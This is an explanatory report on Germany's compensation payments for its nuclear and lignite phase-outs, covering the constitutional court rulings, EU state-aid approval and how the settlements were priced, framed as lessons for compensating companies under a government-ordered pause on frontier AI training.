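# What Germany paid to close its coal and nuclear plants, and what that shows about compensating an AI pause

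## The two German shutdowns and the sums paid

Germany has shut all its nuclear power stations by law, and the law requires its last coal-fired stations to stop by the end of 2038. Energy companies had built these plants lawfully and expected to run them for years longer. The federal government agreed to pay four nuclear operators about €2.43 billion and two lignite power producers up to €4.35 billion. Lignite is a soft brown coal that companies burn beside the mine because it is uneconomical to transport far. The two settlements come to nearly €6.8 billion. RWE is part of both and stands to receive €3.48 billion in all. In both settlements, the owners gave a waiver, a promise not to sue over the closures.

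These cases interest people considering an AI pause, meaning a government-ordered halt to frontier AI training (building new AI models at least as capable as the strongest existing ones). In both, an elected government stopped a lawful industry on grounds of public safety or climate, then had to settle with owners who had invested under the old rules. But Germany closed its plants permanently, while a pause may end, and a company that can restart later loses less than one that never can.

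### How the closures came about

Parliament passed the nuclear phase-out law in 2002. It gave each plant a residual electricity volume, the amount of power the plant could still produce before it had to close. In autumn 2010 parliament increased those volumes, extending the plants' lives, and some owners began to invest on that basis. After the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, a new law that August withdrew the extra volumes and gave every reactor a fixed closing date, the last at the end of 2022. Eight of the country's 17 reactors shut at once, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. The owners sued, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out but required compensation on certain points. The government and the four companies settled in March 2021. *Nuclear phase-out makes our country safer* (2021), a statement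 from the economics ministry (BMWK), gave 31 December 2022 as the deadline for closing the last three reactors, Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2, but they ran until 2023.

Unlike with nuclear power, the government negotiated the coal closures before it legislated. In June 2018 it appointed a commission of political, business and social representatives, which proposed in January 2019 that coal power should end by 2038. The closure law of August 2020 capped coal capacity at 30 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2022, 17 GW in April 2030 and zero after 2038 (European Commission, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418*, 2024). The government bargained directly with RWE in the Rhineland and LEAG in the east, which together held about 90% of lignite capacity at the time. Parliament approved the resulting contract in January 2021, and in October 2022 RWE agreed to leave coal by 2030 for the same money.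 The European Commission, the EU's executive, approved the payment to RWE in December 2023 and the one to LEAG in November 2025. Kędzierski, in *Germany doubles down on gas*, counted 14 GW of coal capacity closed between 2020 and July 2026, with another 7.5 GW moved into an emergency reserve and about 22 GW still on the market.

### Who received what

| Recipient | Sum | For what | Agreed | Approved |
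|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWE (lignite) | €2.6 billion | Early closure of its lignite plants and mines in the Rhineland | Contract of 2021, amended December 2022 | European Commission, 11 December 2023 |
| LEAG (lignite) | Up to €1.75 billion | Mine restoration, support for employees, forgone profits | Contract of 2021, amended 2025 | European Commission, 18 November 2025 |
| Vattenfall (nuclear) | €1,425 million | Residual electricity volumes of the Krümmel and Brunsbüttel plants | March 2021 | German parliament, June 2021 |
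| RWE (nuclear) | €880 million | Residual volume of the Mülheim-Kärlich plant (€860 million); frustrated investment (€20 million) | March 2021 | German parliament, June 2021 |
| EnBW (nuclear) | €80 million | Frustrated investment | March 2021 | German parliament, June 2021 |
| E.ON (nuclear) | €42.5 million | Frustrated investment | March 2021 | German parliament, June 2021 |

Frustrated investment is money that an owner spent in justified reliance on a law that parliament soon reversed. Here it means spending between 28 October 2010 and 16 March 2011, the few months in which the longer lifetimes looked secure. The German environment ministry's summary of its talks with the companies, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, lists €142.5 million for frustrated investment and €2,285 million for electricity that the plants could no longer produce. Roughly 94% of the nuclear compensation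 therefore paid for lost output, and all of that went to Vattenfall and RWE.

Some of the sums in the table are firmer than others. The nuclear payments are lump sums that fell due one month after the amended Atomic Energy Act took effect, under the contract in the Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021). Compensation from Germany raised the 2021 profit of Vattenfall, the Swedish utility, by 12.5 billion Swedish kronor, according to the company's *Year-end report 2021*.

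RWE receives its lignite money in ten yearly instalments, €173 million for each year from 2020 to 2023 and €318 million for each year from 2024 to 2029. LEAG receives €1.2 billion for restoring the mines and for its obligations to employees, regardless of when it stops burning coal. It can receive up to €550 million more, depending on conditions, as Volksstimme's *Milliarden-Entschädigung für Bergbauunternehmen kann fließen* reports. The €1.75 billion total for LEAG is therefore a maximum.

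The table also omits some of what Germany spent on leaving coal. Owners of hard-coal plants, who can import their fuel and do not depend on a nearby mine, could bid in auctions for closure payments, and the coal regions receive separate aid.

The two industries also differ in when compensation was set. For nuclear power, parliament set the closing dates in 2011, but compensation was settled only a decade later. Lexxion's *The European Commission's opening decision in the German lignite phase-out case* calls this a negative experience that is relevant to estimating the risk of closing lignite without a settlement. For lignite, the closure law itself set the sums for RWE and LEAG, so the companies knew from the start what they would get, provided that Brussels agreed.

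### Why Brussels had to agree

State aid is public money that favours a company. EU law generally forbids it because it can harm the company's competitors in other member states, but allows exceptions. The European Commission decides whether an exception applies, and a government must get its approval before paying.

A payment is State aid if it comes from state resources, gives the recipient an advantage, favours particular companies, and affects competition and trade between member states. The lignite payments met all four conditions, so the Commission had to judge whether they qualified for an exception. It used Article 107(3)(c) of the EU's main treaty, which covers aid that develops an economic activity. The Commission approved LEAG's payment as necessary, appropriate and proportionate. It found the payment proportionate because the aid "is limited to the minimum necessary", as quoted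 in Clean Energy Wire's *EU clears €1.75 billion in compensation for early coal plant closures*.

Germany notified both payments to the Commission in December 2020. The Commission opened a formal investigation in March 2021, largely because it doubted profit forecasts that reached decades ahead. Approval took three years for RWE and almost five for LEAG. Klotz (2025) points out in *Lignite Phase Out In Germany* that the companies' duty to close plants began as soon as they had signed, but they could not be paid until the Commission approved. By the day its compensation was approved, RWE had already shut five generating units and a briquette works, according to its *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023), and had received none of the €2.6 billion.

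Approval permits a payment, but the debt here comes from the closure law and the contract. A Saxon energy supplier, eins energie in Sachsen, and others have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision approving RWE's payment, and the case was still pending in November 2025.

The nuclear settlement avoided most of this. Germany and the four companies declared in their contract that it contained no State aid, and set rules for renegotiating it if the European Commission disagreed. Their legal argument was that the Constitutional Court had already found that Germany owed these owners compensation, and paying a company what the state owes it does not favour the company. There was no such judgment for RWE's lignite plants. The Commission refused to apply the same reasoning to them, and one heading in its RWE decision reads "The German nuclear phase-out cannot be used as an analogy".

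### Five ways to measure one loss

A plant that the state closes early is a stranded asset, meaning equipment or a right that loses its value before the end of its expected life. The size of the loss depends on how it is measured, and an invented example shows how much the results can differ.

Suppose a power plant cost €1,000 million to build and its owner expected to run it for 40 years, writing off €25 million of the cost each year. After 30 years the state orders the plant to close. In each of the ten remaining years, the plant would have earned €50 million more than it cost to run.

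The simplest measure is book value, which is what the asset cost less the depreciation already written off. Thirty years of depreciation come to €750 million, so the book value is €250 million. An accountant can read it off the balance sheet without a forecast. But it is based only on past costs and depreciation, so it would be the same even if the plant had been about to lose money every year.

Forgone profits are the profits the owner would have made after the closing date if the state had not ordered the closure. Here they are €50 million a year for ten years, or €500 million, which is twice the book value. A government that paid both amounts would pay for part of the loss twice, because the owner would have recovered the last €250 million of the building cost from the yearly €50 million.

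Paying the full €500 million today would also be too much, because much of it would have arrived years later. Net present value converts future money into one sum today using a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which future money is marked down. The German lignite calculations used 7.5%. At that rate, €50 million due in one year is worth 50 ÷ 1.075, or €46.5 million, now. The same amount due in ten years is worth 50 ÷ 1.075¹⁰, or about €24 million. Adding up all ten years gives €343 million.

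All of these forward-looking figures depend on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the closure order. The example assumed ten more profitable years. Suppose instead that the rising price of carbon permits, which coal plants must buy for their emissions, would have forced the plant to close after four years anyway. Forgone profits then fall to €200 million, and their net present value to about €167 million. The owner and the government can therefore agree on the plant's cost, age and yearly earnings and still differ by €176 million in net present value, because they disagree about how long it would have stayed profitable, which nobody can observe once the plant is ordered to close.

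The measures can differ even more for an older plant. If the order had come after 40 years and the plant had been fit for ten more, its book value would have been zero, but its forgone profits would still have been €500 million. RWE's lignite plants are in roughly this position. Germany told the European Commission that 14 of the 16 would be fully written off by their closing dates. The two newest, Neurath F and G, would still have a combined book value of about €570 million in March 2030. Germany nevertheless justified the payment by forgone profits, which its consultants estimated at €2.2 billion in net present value.

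The compensation also needs discounting before it is compared with the consultants' €2.2 billion. RWE's €2.6 billion, spread over ten instalments, had a net present value of €1.7 billion. The consultants counted profits only up to the end of 2026, so all of their €2.2 billion came from eight old units that closed, or were due to close, before then. The calculation that Germany submitted showed no loss at Neurath F and G, although those two units would account for all of RWE's loss if it were measured by book value.

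## Deciding what the state owes: the nuclear court rulings

The size of an owner's loss does not determine how much of it the state must bear. For the nuclear plants, judges decided this before anyone agreed on a sum. E.ON, RWE, Vattenfall and the company that ran the Krümmel plant challenged the law of August 2011 in Germany's constitutional court. EnBW, the fourth operator, did not. None of the complainants challenged the 2002 phase-out, so the judges took as given that each plant already had a limited amount of power left to produce.

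On 6 December 2016, the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) left the closing dates in place and rejected most of the complaints, but it found two kinds of loss that parliament could not make the owners bear. It also ordered the government to refund a third of RWE's and Vattenfall's legal costs and a quarter of E.ON's, which roughly indicates how far each company had succeeded.

### How a company owned by Sweden could complain

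Vattenfall faced a hurdle that its competitors did not, because the Swedish state owns all of it. German public bodies normally cannot bring a complaint about their own fundamental rights, since the court has long held that the state, which is bound by those rights, cannot also claim them.

The judges found that this reasoning does not fit a foreign state well. Sweden has no duty to guarantee the rights of people in Germany, and Vattenfall holds no public power there. A German public owner can oppose a federal law from within the state, but Vattenfall could not, and ordinary German courts usually cannot set aside an act of parliament. Still, the judges conceded that the constitution protects the property of private persons, and no private person ultimately owned Vattenfall's shares.

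The judges resolved the matter through EU law. The EU treaty lets a company from one member state set up business in another, and this freedom covers publicly owned companies run for profit. Barring Vattenfall from court while letting its private competitors sue would have required a strong public reason. The judges saw none, so they allowed the complaint as an exception. Because the exception rests largely on EU law, a company owned by a non-EU government could not count on the same treatment.

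### Why a closure order is not expropriation

Under Article 14 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the state must always pay compensation when it expropriates property. It usually owes nothing when it only changes what owners may do with their property, which German lawyers call determining its "content and limits". The companies argued that cancelling years of permitted production amounted to expropriating part of their plants.

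The court disagreed because it defines expropriation as a transfer of property from its owner to the state or to someone the state favours. After August 2011 the companies still owned their reactors and land, and nobody else had obtained the right to produce the cancelled power. On this view, a ban on using property is not expropriation, even if it leaves the property almost worthless.

The court's earlier rulings had been inconsistent on whether expropriation requires someone to acquire the property, so the judges explained why they required it. Constitutional property in Germany now includes shares, patents, copyrights, social insurance entitlements and a tenant's possession of a home. Parliament needs room to reshape such different rights, and it would lose that room if every removal of a right counted as expropriation. The judges added that a state which removes property without wanting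 it for itself usually does so because the property is flawed or harms the public, as when it confiscates a criminal's gains or bans imports of certain dog breeds.

Because such a narrow definition could leave owners with very little protection, the court added a safeguard. When a law strips owners of specific property interests without transferring them to anyone, parliament must examine with particular care whether the law needs to include a settlement to be acceptable. The test is proportionality, which means the law must pursue a legitimate aim, help achieve it, use the mildest of the equally effective means, and not burden owners out of proportion to the public benefit.

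The government passed most of this test easily, because closing reactors earlier ends their risk earlier. It did not help the companies' case that reactors just across the border would keep running, since the law only had to reduce risk inside Germany. The main dispute was whether the burden on the owners was reasonable.

Even then, compensation is the exception, and parliament should first try to soften a law through exemptions or transition periods. An owner also may not accept an excessive law and then claim compensation from the state, but has to challenge the law itself.

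### What the companies actually owned

Whether a burden is reasonable depends on what the owner has lost. The land, the reactors and the ability to make electricity with them were plainly property, but a licence to run a reactor was not. The state bans operating dangerous plants and lifts the ban case by case, so the licence is a permission. The company holding it cannot dispose of it like a possession and did not acquire it mainly through its own effort.

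The judges refused to treat the residual electricity volumes as property in their own right, because a company could transfer a volume only to another German nuclear plant, as a rule from an older plant to a newer one, and without a plant the volume was worthless. But from 2002 a reactor could run only for as long as it had volume left, so cutting the volume also cut the use of the reactor. The volumes therefore shared in the plants' protection.

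In 2002, parliament allocated an electricity volume to RWE's Mülheim-Kärlich plant, which had already shut for good. RWE received the volume in a settlement, in return for dropping a damages case against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and withdrawing its application for a licence. The court gave this volume at least as much protection as the others because RWE had given up a damages claim to get it.

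The judges also held that the constitution does not protect mere prospects of revenue and profit. An owner who forgoes profits, in the sense of the worked example above, has therefore lost property only if the profits come from a use of the plant that the law had secured. The judges stressed too that nuclear plants have a strong "social dimension", because they supply the public with power, can cause extreme harm and produce waste that nobody yet knows how to dispose of for good. This gave parliament wide freedom to regulate the plants, though it still had to take the owners' interests into account.

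### Acting on Fukushima without new evidence

The companies called the 2011 law irrational. In late 2010 parliament had found the known risks of German reactors acceptable for an average of twelve more years. Within months it reversed itself, although the Fukushima accident had revealed nothing new about reactors in Germany. The judges accepted this last point, which was almost undisputed by then, but still upheld the closing dates.

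A serious reactor accident is extremely unlikely but would do extremely wide damage. The judges regarded accepting such a risk as a political decision, which parliament may tie to public acceptance and revise when acceptance falls. With such a technology, an event can therefore matter legally even if it changes only people's awareness of the danger. The court would have accepted the aim of quickly removing the remaining risk even if parliament had only reassessed how much risk it would tolerate.

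The judges held that a serious interference with rights needs weighty public reasons, based on realistic dangers behind the public's fears. When a sudden change of policy destroys legally protected investments, a wish to follow public opinion will often not be enough on its own. The 2011 law met this standard because it protected life, health and the environment. On average, each reactor would run for twelve years less than parliament had planned in 2010 and leave correspondingly less waste.

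Under the court rulings, a government has great freedom to stop a high-risk activity, but considerably less freedom to refuse compensation for stopping it.

### The extension of 2010: no payment

The companies received no compensation for their largest loss, the extra output that parliament had granted them with the 2010 extension. It came to more than 1,804 terawatt-hours (TWh), almost twice what the plants still had left from their 2002 allowance. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, and a German reactor produced about 10 TWh a year.

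The judges considered whether the companies had a legitimate expectation of keeping the extra volumes granted in 2010, meaning reliance on existing law that a court will protect when the law changes. They found the claim weak in several respects. The companies had given nothing in return for the volumes. Parliament had granted them as part of an energy policy that used nuclear power as a bridge to other sources. It was not making up for an earlier injury, since it did not believe at the time that the lifetimes set in 2002 violated anyone's rights.

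The extension was also short-lived. The federal gazette published it on 13 December 2010, the government declared a moratorium in March 2011, and the cancellation took effect on 6 August. The companies could not have reorganised their business around twelve more years in that time. Their expectation of those years was too weak to justify a payment, given the large reduction in risk.

### The volumes of 2002: settlement for Vattenfall and RWE

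The older electricity volumes came from a deal that the government negotiated with the operators in 2000 and 2001. The operators accepted the end of nuclear power, and the government promised them undisturbed operation until they had used up their volumes. The negotiators calculated the volumes from a standard operating life of 32 years, which was meant to let owners recover their investment and earn an adequate profit. The volumes were therefore already a form of compensation for losing a right to operate that had had no time limit.

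They were also the core of a transitional arrangement, which the court protects more strongly than ordinary law. When parliament ends an activity but lets existing operators carry on for a while, it has already weighed the public interest and told them they can rely on the result. It can break that promise early only if it expects that keeping it would seriously harm important public interests, and a changed political view of the risk is not enough. The change in political opinion after Fukushima could justify cancelling the extension granted in 2010, but it could not by itself justify cutting into the 2002 agreement.

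The 2011 law left the older electricity volumes in place, but some companies could not use theirs up before the new closing dates. A company could move volumes from closed plants to running ones, so its ability to use them up depended on how many running plants it had left.

| Company | Expected position when its last plant closes | Share of its 2002 volume | Share of what it had left at the end of 2010 |
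|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | About 46 TWh unused | About 30% | About 66% |
| RWE | 36 to 42 TWh unused | 5 to 6% | 19 to 22% |
| E.ON | Room for more than 35 TWh extra | – | – |
| EnBW | Room for at least 9 TWh extra | – | – |

Vattenfall and RWE could in theory have sold their surplus to E.ON and EnBW, but the judges did not consider this a reasonable option. The two buyers could have used only roughly 44 TWh of the more than 80 TWh on offer, and E.ON alone accounted for two-thirds to three-quarters of the demand, so the buyers could have largely set the price.

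The closing dates also treated competitors unequally, and the court found no good reason for this. Vattenfall's shortfall arose mainly because parliament put Krümmel in the first group to close, after a little over 27 years of operation. Krümmel was the only plant that fell well short of the promised 32 years. RWE's shortfall came mainly from the Mülheim-Kärlich volume, which had never been tied to a working RWE plant. Parliament could have avoided both problems by arranging the closing dates differently, without moving the final date.

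Honouring the bargain would also have added little risk to the public. The unusable volumes equalled about eight and a half years of one reactor's output, compared with about 262 such years in the total that parliament allocated in 2002. The court weighed together the strong promise, the large loss, the unequal treatment and the small gain in safety from breaking the promise. It did not say whether any one of these would have been enough on its own.

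### Money spent in reliance on the extension

Some owners had invested in their plants because parliament told them the plants would run for longer. E.ON cited its work at Isar 1 and Unterweser. RWE argued that without the extension it would have closed Biblis A in mid-2011 and spent nothing more on refitting it. In a statement carried by Flux Energie's *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court*, E.ON put its spending at several hundred million euros, far more than the €42.5 million it eventually received.

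Parliament was free to withdraw the extension, but the judges held that it could not leave the companies to bear the cost of investments they had made in reliance on it. Parliament had encouraged those investments, and the companies did not have to expect it to abandon its own energy policy before the next election. An owner has no claim to the profits that the extra twelve years would have brought, but it does have a claim concerning money that it spent at the lawmakers' prompting and can no longer recover.

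The court limited this claim to the few months between October 2010 and March 2011, a period the settlement later adopted. Protection began only when the Bundestag voted for the extension. The governing parties had promised the extension in their coalition agreement a year earlier and introduced the bill in September 2010, but a company that invests before the vote does so at its own risk. Protection ended when the environment ministry gave notice of the moratorium. Lawyers had disputed whether the 2010 law was valid without the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states. The court did not hold this against the investors, because people often dispute whether a law is constitutional and only the court can decide.

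Owners who had invested to use the electricity volumes allocated in 2002 could not claim separately for that investment. It was not lost, because they would either produce the electricity or receive a substitute for it. The companies bore all other burdens of the closing dates.

Wolters Kluwer's *The German Constitutional Court Judgment in the Vattenfall case* finds the court's test strikingly similar to the reasoning of international investment tribunals, which also consider the expectations that a state has itself created.

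### The failed repair of 2018

The judges left the 2011 law in force because its defects affected only marginal parts of an otherwise valid phase-out. They gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct the defects. Parliament could extend the lives of certain plants, ensure that owners could transfer their volumes on reasonable terms, or pay compensation. Compensation had to be appropriate but could be less than the full value of the owner's loss.

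Parliament chose a mixture in the Sixteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, dated 10 July 2018. A company with unusable electricity volumes first had to make serious efforts to sell them to competitors on adequate terms. It could claim money from the state only if those efforts failed, and not before 2023 (research service of the Deutscher Bundestag, 2020). Vattenfall challenged this law in the Constitutional Court too, and won again on 29 September 2020.

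The law had never taken effect. Parliament had provided that it would start only once the European Commission either approved the payments as State aid or stated in binding form that they needed no approval. The government consulted the Commission informally but never formally notified it of the scheme. On 4 July 2018 the Commission's competition department wrote that it saw no need for a notification, and the environment ministry then announced that the law was in force.

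Under the Commission's own code, however, such letters are informal and do not bind it. The EU's General Court had confirmed this in July 2019, in a case that Vattenfall brought. The Federal Constitutional Court's *16th AtG Amendment* (2020) explains that people must be able to tell when a law begins to apply to them, and nobody could have foreseen that "binding" would cover an expressly non-binding letter. The rules on frustrated investments also failed to take effect, although they were not at issue in the case.

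The government could have avoided this. It had formally notified an earlier nuclear waste law with a similar condition and received a proper decision in 2017. By February 2020, the drafters of the coal closure law had deliberately left out the word "binding".

The Federal Constitutional Court found in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that the scheme would have failed even with a valid start date, because its content was also defective. The state may refuse to pay an owner who turns down a reasonable private sale. But the companies could not know, when negotiating, which terms the authorities would later consider reasonable. They had to accept what might be a bad price or risk getting nothing.

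The other defect concerned shared ownership. Vattenfall held 50% of Krümmel and 66.6% of Brunsbüttel (Páez-Salgado 2021, *A Battle on Two Fronts*). E.ON's nuclear subsidiary, PreussenElektra, owned the rest, but under the 2016 judgment only Vattenfall had a right to compensation. The 2018 law therefore cut the claims to half for Krümmel and two-thirds for Brunsbüttel, and Vattenfall feared that other conditions in the law would reduce them a second time. The judges did not decide whether this would happen, but they objected that parliament had left the answer unclear. They said parliament should have defined the compensation itself instead of leaving the details to the companies.

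Svenja Schulze, the environment minister, said the order left the phase-out untouched and concerned only "a marginal issue", according to Clean Energy Wire's *Court forces Germany to revisit phase-out compensation for nuclear operators*. She was right that the phase-out was unaffected, but the compensation was less marginal. The same report put the expected total for all companies at €1 billion, and the settlement a few months later came to more than twice that. The legal scholar Markus Ludwigs, in Verfassungsblog's *Vermeidbar und vorhersagbar* (2020), called the defeat avoidable and predictable because the bill had already met heavy criticism at its committee hearing.

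### Objections from operators and from opponents of payment

The operators thought the court had protected them too little. Besides their argument about expropriation, they complained that parliament had rushed the 2011 law through without proper investigation. The judges replied that the constitution does not separately require parliament to investigate the facts or state its reasons, only that the finished law be justified.

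The operators also argued that the 2011 law broke a rule against restricting fundamental rights through a law made for a single case, since it listed individual plants. The court disagreed because the law covered every remaining nuclear plant and did not single out one owner. RWE and E.ON also invoked the freedom to pursue an occupation, but the court held that in this case it protected a business no more than its property rights did.

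Vattenfall wanted compensation for its whole financial loss and had already gone to international arbitration. IELP Blog's *The Vattenfall Investment Arbitration* (2016) quotes its general counsel, Anne Gynnerstedt, as saying that the company had seen "no other way of obtaining compensation". The 2016 judgment made it possible to obtain compensation within Germany, but more limited compensation than Vattenfall wanted.

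Opponents of payment found the court too generous. Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a Green member of parliament who chaired its environment committee, called Vattenfall's claims "impertinent" because safety defects had kept Krümmel and Brunsbüttel out of operation for years before they closed. The court had addressed a version of this argument in 2016. Until August 2011 the law limited how much power a plant could produce but set no deadline for producing it, so the operators could allow for long technical stoppages.

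The judges also did not accept that safety explained Krümmel's early closure. Nobody had shown them a specific, current defect at the plant, and the government had not relied on one. Reactors of the same type had reported more incidents on average, but that was not enough. If officials did have concerns about the plant, they could have used their existing safety powers. This answers Kotting-Uhl as a matter of law, but it depends on what the government chose to argue. If officials had documented particular defects at Krümmel, the judges might have struck a different balance.

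Another objection was that taxpayers had subsidised nuclear power for decades. The judges accepted that subsidies can give parliament more freedom to regulate an industry, but the owners had still paid for the plants and their upkeep, and the plants remained their property. The judges gave a similar answer to the argument that owners of such a dangerous technology deserve no compensation. Danger gives parliament more freedom to decide whether to stop an activity, but paying owners for a limited part of their loss does not slow the closures.

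### Questions for any forced halt

The two rulings apply German constitutional law to one industry, and other countries draw the lines elsewhere. The questions the judges asked can still be put to any government that orders a lawful activity to stop:

1. Does the state, or anyone it favours, acquire the asset? In Germany this makes it expropriation, and the state must pay.
2. What exactly does the owner lose? The use of a plant counts as property. A permit on its own does not, and neither does the hope of future profit.
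3. How did the owner come by it? An owner has a stronger claim to something it invested in, or received in exchange for giving up another right, than to a benefit that politicians granted for their own reasons.
4. Had the state already promised a transition period? If so, a change in the political mood is not a sufficient reason to cut it short.
5. What did the owner spend because of the law, between the vote that passed it and the first official warning that it would change?
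6. Does the halt hit some competitors much harder than others, and can the government explain why?
7. Is the owner responsible for the danger that justifies the halt? The court named this as especially important when deciding whether a settlement is due.
8. Could a later date, an exemption or a transferable allowance reduce the loss without money, and how much safety would that cost?
9. Has the state already made up for the same loss in another way?
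10. Can owners tell from the law itself when it starts, what they must do to claim, and how the state will calculate the payment?

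## How the nuclear settlement was priced

The Constitutional Court had required an appropriate payment but had not named a sum or explained how to calculate one. The government and the companies disagreed about the method until March 2021, when they reached a deal. Parliament then wrote the sums into the Eighteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act.

### From volumes to payments

The federal government's *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), the draft amendment with its explanatory memorandum, gives the volumes and payments. The contract published by the Bundestag gives the price, €33.22 per megawatt-hour (MWh) that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce in their own reactors. One terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million MWh, so RWE's payment for 25.9 TWh is 25.9 million × €33.22, or €860.4 million. Vattenfall's payment has three parts.

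| Company and plant | Volume (TWh) | Federal payment per MWh | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWE, Mülheim-Kärlich | 25.900 | €33.22 | €860.4 million |
| Vattenfall, Brunsbüttel | 7.333 | €33.22 | €243.6 million |
| Vattenfall, Krümmel, unusable | 28.023 | €33.22 | €930.9 million |
| Vattenfall, Krümmel, sold to E.ON | 13.000 | €19.30 | €250.9 million |
| All | 74.256 | – | €2,285.8 million |

Vattenfall (2021) explained the Krümmel volume in its comments on the draft. The plant had 88.2 TWh left when the 2011 law took effect, and Vattenfall's half was 44.1 TWh. The court had ruled that an owner must first use what it can in other reactors in which it holds a share. Vattenfall's 20% share of Brokdorf, which E.ON ran until the end of 2021, could absorb 3.1 TWh, leaving 41.0 TWh to compensate. At €33.22 per MWh, deducting the 3.1 TWh saved the government about €103 million.

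E.ON's reactors could use 13 of those 41 TWh. E.ON refused to pay more than €13.92 per MWh, and Vattenfall refused to accept less. The government therefore added €19.30 to E.ON's price, so that Vattenfall received €33.22 for this power too. E.ON's purchase brought Vattenfall another €181 million and raised its total to €1,606 million, according to Vattenfall's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out*. Without the sale, the government would have had to pay that €181 million itself.

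The volume credited to RWE is much smaller than the 36 to 42 TWh the court had expected the company to lose. The government's only explanation was that this volume is the power RWE's own reactors could not produce.

The other €142.5 million of the settlement, shared by EnBW, E.ON and RWE, covers frustrated investments. The government published no formula for this part. The three companies had applied for about €280 million under the 2018 law for work on six reactors, and they received roughly half of that.

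### Where €33.22 came from

The government wanted to put RWE and Vattenfall in the same position as E.ON, which could use its 2002 volumes in its own reactors. It therefore estimated what a typical operator would earn from one more megawatt-hour of nuclear power. BMU (2021), a report by the environment ministry to a Bundestag committee, sets out the calculation:

1. Take the market price of power, combining spot prices with futures prices, because operators sell part of their output in advance.
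2. Subtract the costs of a reactor that was actually running.
3. Add back expenses that use no cash in the same year, such as depreciation, to get a yearly cash surplus.
4. Convert the yearly surpluses into one present value per MWh.
5. Allow for tax at 30%, the typical rate for a German company.

The result was €33.22 before tax and €23.25 after tax. The ministry did not publish the power price, the costs or the discount rate behind these figures. The accounting firm Warth & Klein Grant Thornton reviewed the calculation for the government and found it consistent and its result appropriate.

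Wolfgang Irrek, an energy economist at the Ruhr West University of Applied Sciences, tried to reproduce the result from public data in *Zur Höhe der Ausgleichszahlung für nicht mehr verstrombare Strommengen* (2021) and could not. He took an average power price of €43.11 per MWh and subtracted cash costs of €27.52 from Brokdorf's accounts. This left a surplus of €15.59 before tax, less than half of the government's figure. When he left out costs that a plant bears whether or not it produces, he got between €13.73 and €24.47, depending on which costs he counted. At €15.59, the government would have owed RWE and Vattenfall just under €1 billion instead of €2.29 billion.

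Much of the gap may come from the years each side used for power prices. Irrek averaged prices from August 2011 to the end of 2022, while the government's calculation used prices from 2019 onwards. The later period fits the court's reasoning about unequal treatment, because E.ON was using up Krümmel's volumes in those years. It fits less well with what would have happened if Krümmel had stayed open, because the plant would have produced much of its power earlier, at the prices of that time. Irrek called his figures a rough estimate. He did not discount them and had no access to the companies' internal accounts.

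In a few years, the parties and their critics put very different prices on the same kind of megawatt-hour:

| Price per MWh | Origin |
|---|---|
| €8.16 | E.ON's fallback offer in a lawsuit against Vattenfall, in which it mainly demanded its half of Krümmel's volume for free |
| €13.92 | E.ON's purchase from Vattenfall in the 2021 settlement |
| €15.59 | Irrek's estimate of the lost cash surplus |
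| €27.83 | Sale agreed between Vattenfall and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary in 2019 |
| €33.22 | Federal compensation in 2021 |

The €13.92 per megawatt-hour that E.ON paid is hard to reconcile with the compensation price of €33.22. If another megawatt-hour was worth €33.22 to the operator of a running reactor, E.ON bought 13 TWh at well under half their value, and the government paid Vattenfall the €251 million difference. If €13.92 was closer to the real value, the government overpaid on all 74 TWh. The court's finding that E.ON could largely dictate the price supports the first interpretation. Irrek noted that €13.92 was within a range he found understandable. Each additional euro per megawatt-hour in the compensation price raised the total by about €74 million, so the choice of method mattered far more than the exact volumes.

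### What Vattenfall gave up

Anna Borg, Vattenfall's chief executive, called the settlement a "conservative implementation of the court decisions" that her company could accept in the end. Vattenfall identified real concessions in its comments on the draft, though it had reason to sound modest because it was receiving €1.4 billion.

The largest was interest. The state interfered with Vattenfall's property in August 2011 but did not pay until late 2021. Vattenfall argued that German and EU property law entitled it to interest for those years, which would have raised the bill considerably. Under the contract, the payments settle any claim to interest, and the government described this as having taken interest into account. Vattenfall objected to that wording because the calculation included no interest from 2011 onwards and the company had merely accepted a package without it.

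Ten years of interest at 3% a year would have added about a third to the payment. That addition would be fair only if the payment reflected what the lost output was worth in 2011, but the price of €33.22 came from power sales between 2019 and 2022. Nobody can claim ten years of interest on money they would have earned in 2021. Vattenfall could have asked for a 2011 value plus interest or for recent prices without interest, and it received recent prices.

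Tax also reduces what the companies keep. They cannot claim back any tax they pay on the compensation, and the government transfers the money only to German bank accounts so that the tax authorities can reach it. At the 30% rate in the ministry's calculation, Vattenfall would keep about €1 billion of its €1.425 billion.

Vattenfall also had to undo earlier sales. Since July 2019, the company that ran Krümmel had sold 39 TWh of the plant's volume to reactors run by E.ON. The settlement treated 37 TWh of this as having always belonged to E.ON, and the other 2 TWh as Vattenfall's contribution to Brokdorf. The Krümmel company therefore had to return the purchase money, without interest, so part of the €1.6 billion that Vattenfall received in 2021 replaced income from those sales.

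Members of the Bundestag asked BMU, the environment ministry, whether the draft reflected the court's remark that compensation need not cover the full value of the loss. The ministry replied that parliament had wide discretion and that €33.22 per megawatt-hour did not exceed what the constitution required. Yet the formula is meant to cover the whole after-tax profit on each megawatt-hour, with no reduction for the public interest in closing the plants. The main discount came from the interest that Vattenfall gave up, though whether this counts as a discount depends on the valuation date.

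### Vattenfall's case in Washington

While the German court cases were under way, Vattenfall was also suing Germany at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration centre in Washington. It filed the case on 14 May 2012 under the Energy Charter Treaty, according to the case summary *Vattenfall AB and others v. Federal Republic of Germany*. The treaty protects foreign investments in energy and lets investors take a state to arbitration without first going through its courts. Germany's own energy companies could not bring such a claim against their government.

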